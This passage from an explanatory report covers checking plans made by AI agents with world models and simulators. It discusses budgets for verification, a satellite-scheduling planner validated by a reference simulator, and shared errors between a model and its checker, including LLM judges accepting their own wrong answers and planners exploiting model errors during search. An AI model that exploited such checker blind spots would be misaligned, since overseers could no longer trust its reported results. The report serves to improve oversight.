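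The team's detector fills the image memory with a marker before the simulator draws each frame. If much of the marker remains afterward, the simulator failed to draw the frame properly. In 200 paired episodes of direct control, the team's published fix turned three failures into successes and no successes into failures. With it, the official success rate of 67.1% for direct control would rise by only about 0.25 points.

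Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa in the configuration they tested. The 65% comes from an unusually compute-heavy setup that no official RoboCasa result uses. Other ways of generating candidates might produce more useful differences. The fix applies only to this software, but the detector's principle could work in other simulators.

### Counting checks in the budget

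If a planner spends its whole budget on search, it has nothing left to test the plan it chooses. The table shows what some checks would add to the running example's two-step search, which uses 342 simulated steps and costs $0.68. Every model call is assumed to cost as much as a simulated step.

| Check | Extra calls | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in ordinary code | 0 | almost nothing |
| Four more models for every step | 1,368 | $2.74 |
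| Four more models for one winning rollout | 8 | $0.02 |
| 39 fresh two-step rollouts for each of two finalists | 156 | $0.31 |
| Up to six read-only queries for every step | up to 2,052 | up to $4.10 |

The search leaves 158 of the 500 allowed steps, which is enough to run fresh rollouts of the top two candidates but not to run extra models at every step. An admission request should include these checks so that the policy reserves budget for them too.

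Testing only the final candidates uses few resources, but the search can still exploit model errors. If the top candidate fails, the second-best may have benefited from the same error. The round-trip check avoids this by influencing which candidates are chosen in every round.

*OrbitWeaver* (Luo and Zhang, 2026) uses a fast simulator to explore and a more detailed reference simulator to validate. Its language agent plans how computing jobs should share the optical links between satellites in a proposed orbital data center. The fast simulator treats each group communication as a single event, while the reference simulator tracks every participating processor. The reference simulator also checks that every operation has finished, that the participants in each communication match, and that no communication is left over.

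The agent can make 64 fast requests and eight reference requests per planning session. Invalid plans, failed runs and answers from the cache count toward these limits. The controller starts with a validated default plan and replaces it only when the reference simulator finds a faster one. If time runs out, the controller can deliver a validated plan immediately.

OrbitWeaver's plans reduced the average job completion time by 6.2% to 33.5% compared with three published methods. Luo and Zhang measured this with the same reference simulator used to select the plans. Both simulators also use the same recorded computation times, routes and link speeds, so an error in these inputs could affect exploration, validation and the final results.

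### Errors that the model and its checker share

Suppose a world model gets 10% of its predictions wrong, and a checker misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the predictions are wrong and pass the check. If the checker fails in many of the same cases as the model and misses six errors in ten, the share rises to 6%.

When the same language model predicts results and checks them, it is more likely to miss its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had written each answer. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself. In Agentic World Modeling, the same language model predicts the results of actions and judges whether the simulated task succeeded, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

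Checking results with a different model may help, but how much is uncertain. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

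*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. An operator can measure the overlap on the agent's own tasks by giving both models cases with known outcomes.

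Some errors are difficult for any language model to notice. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes but carry an early error through a solution so consistently that checkers accept it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. For example, a simulated database switch might omit the fact that the standby has no backups. A required "backup status" field would expose the omission, though the model could still fill it in wrongly.

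A check is more likely to catch errors that both models share if it uses different evidence. The web-service agent could restart one server out of ten and compare the result with its prediction before restarting the rest. The result of a real trial doesn't depend on whether either model is accurate. However, some actions, such as switching the only live database, can't be tried on a small scale.

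Stricter checks also reject more good plans. Suppose 5 plans in 100 are bad, and a check catches 90% of the bad ones but rejects 10% of the good ones. On average, it stops 4.5 bad plans and 9.5 good ones. That would be a poor trade for clearing a cache, but it could be a good one for an irreversible database switch.
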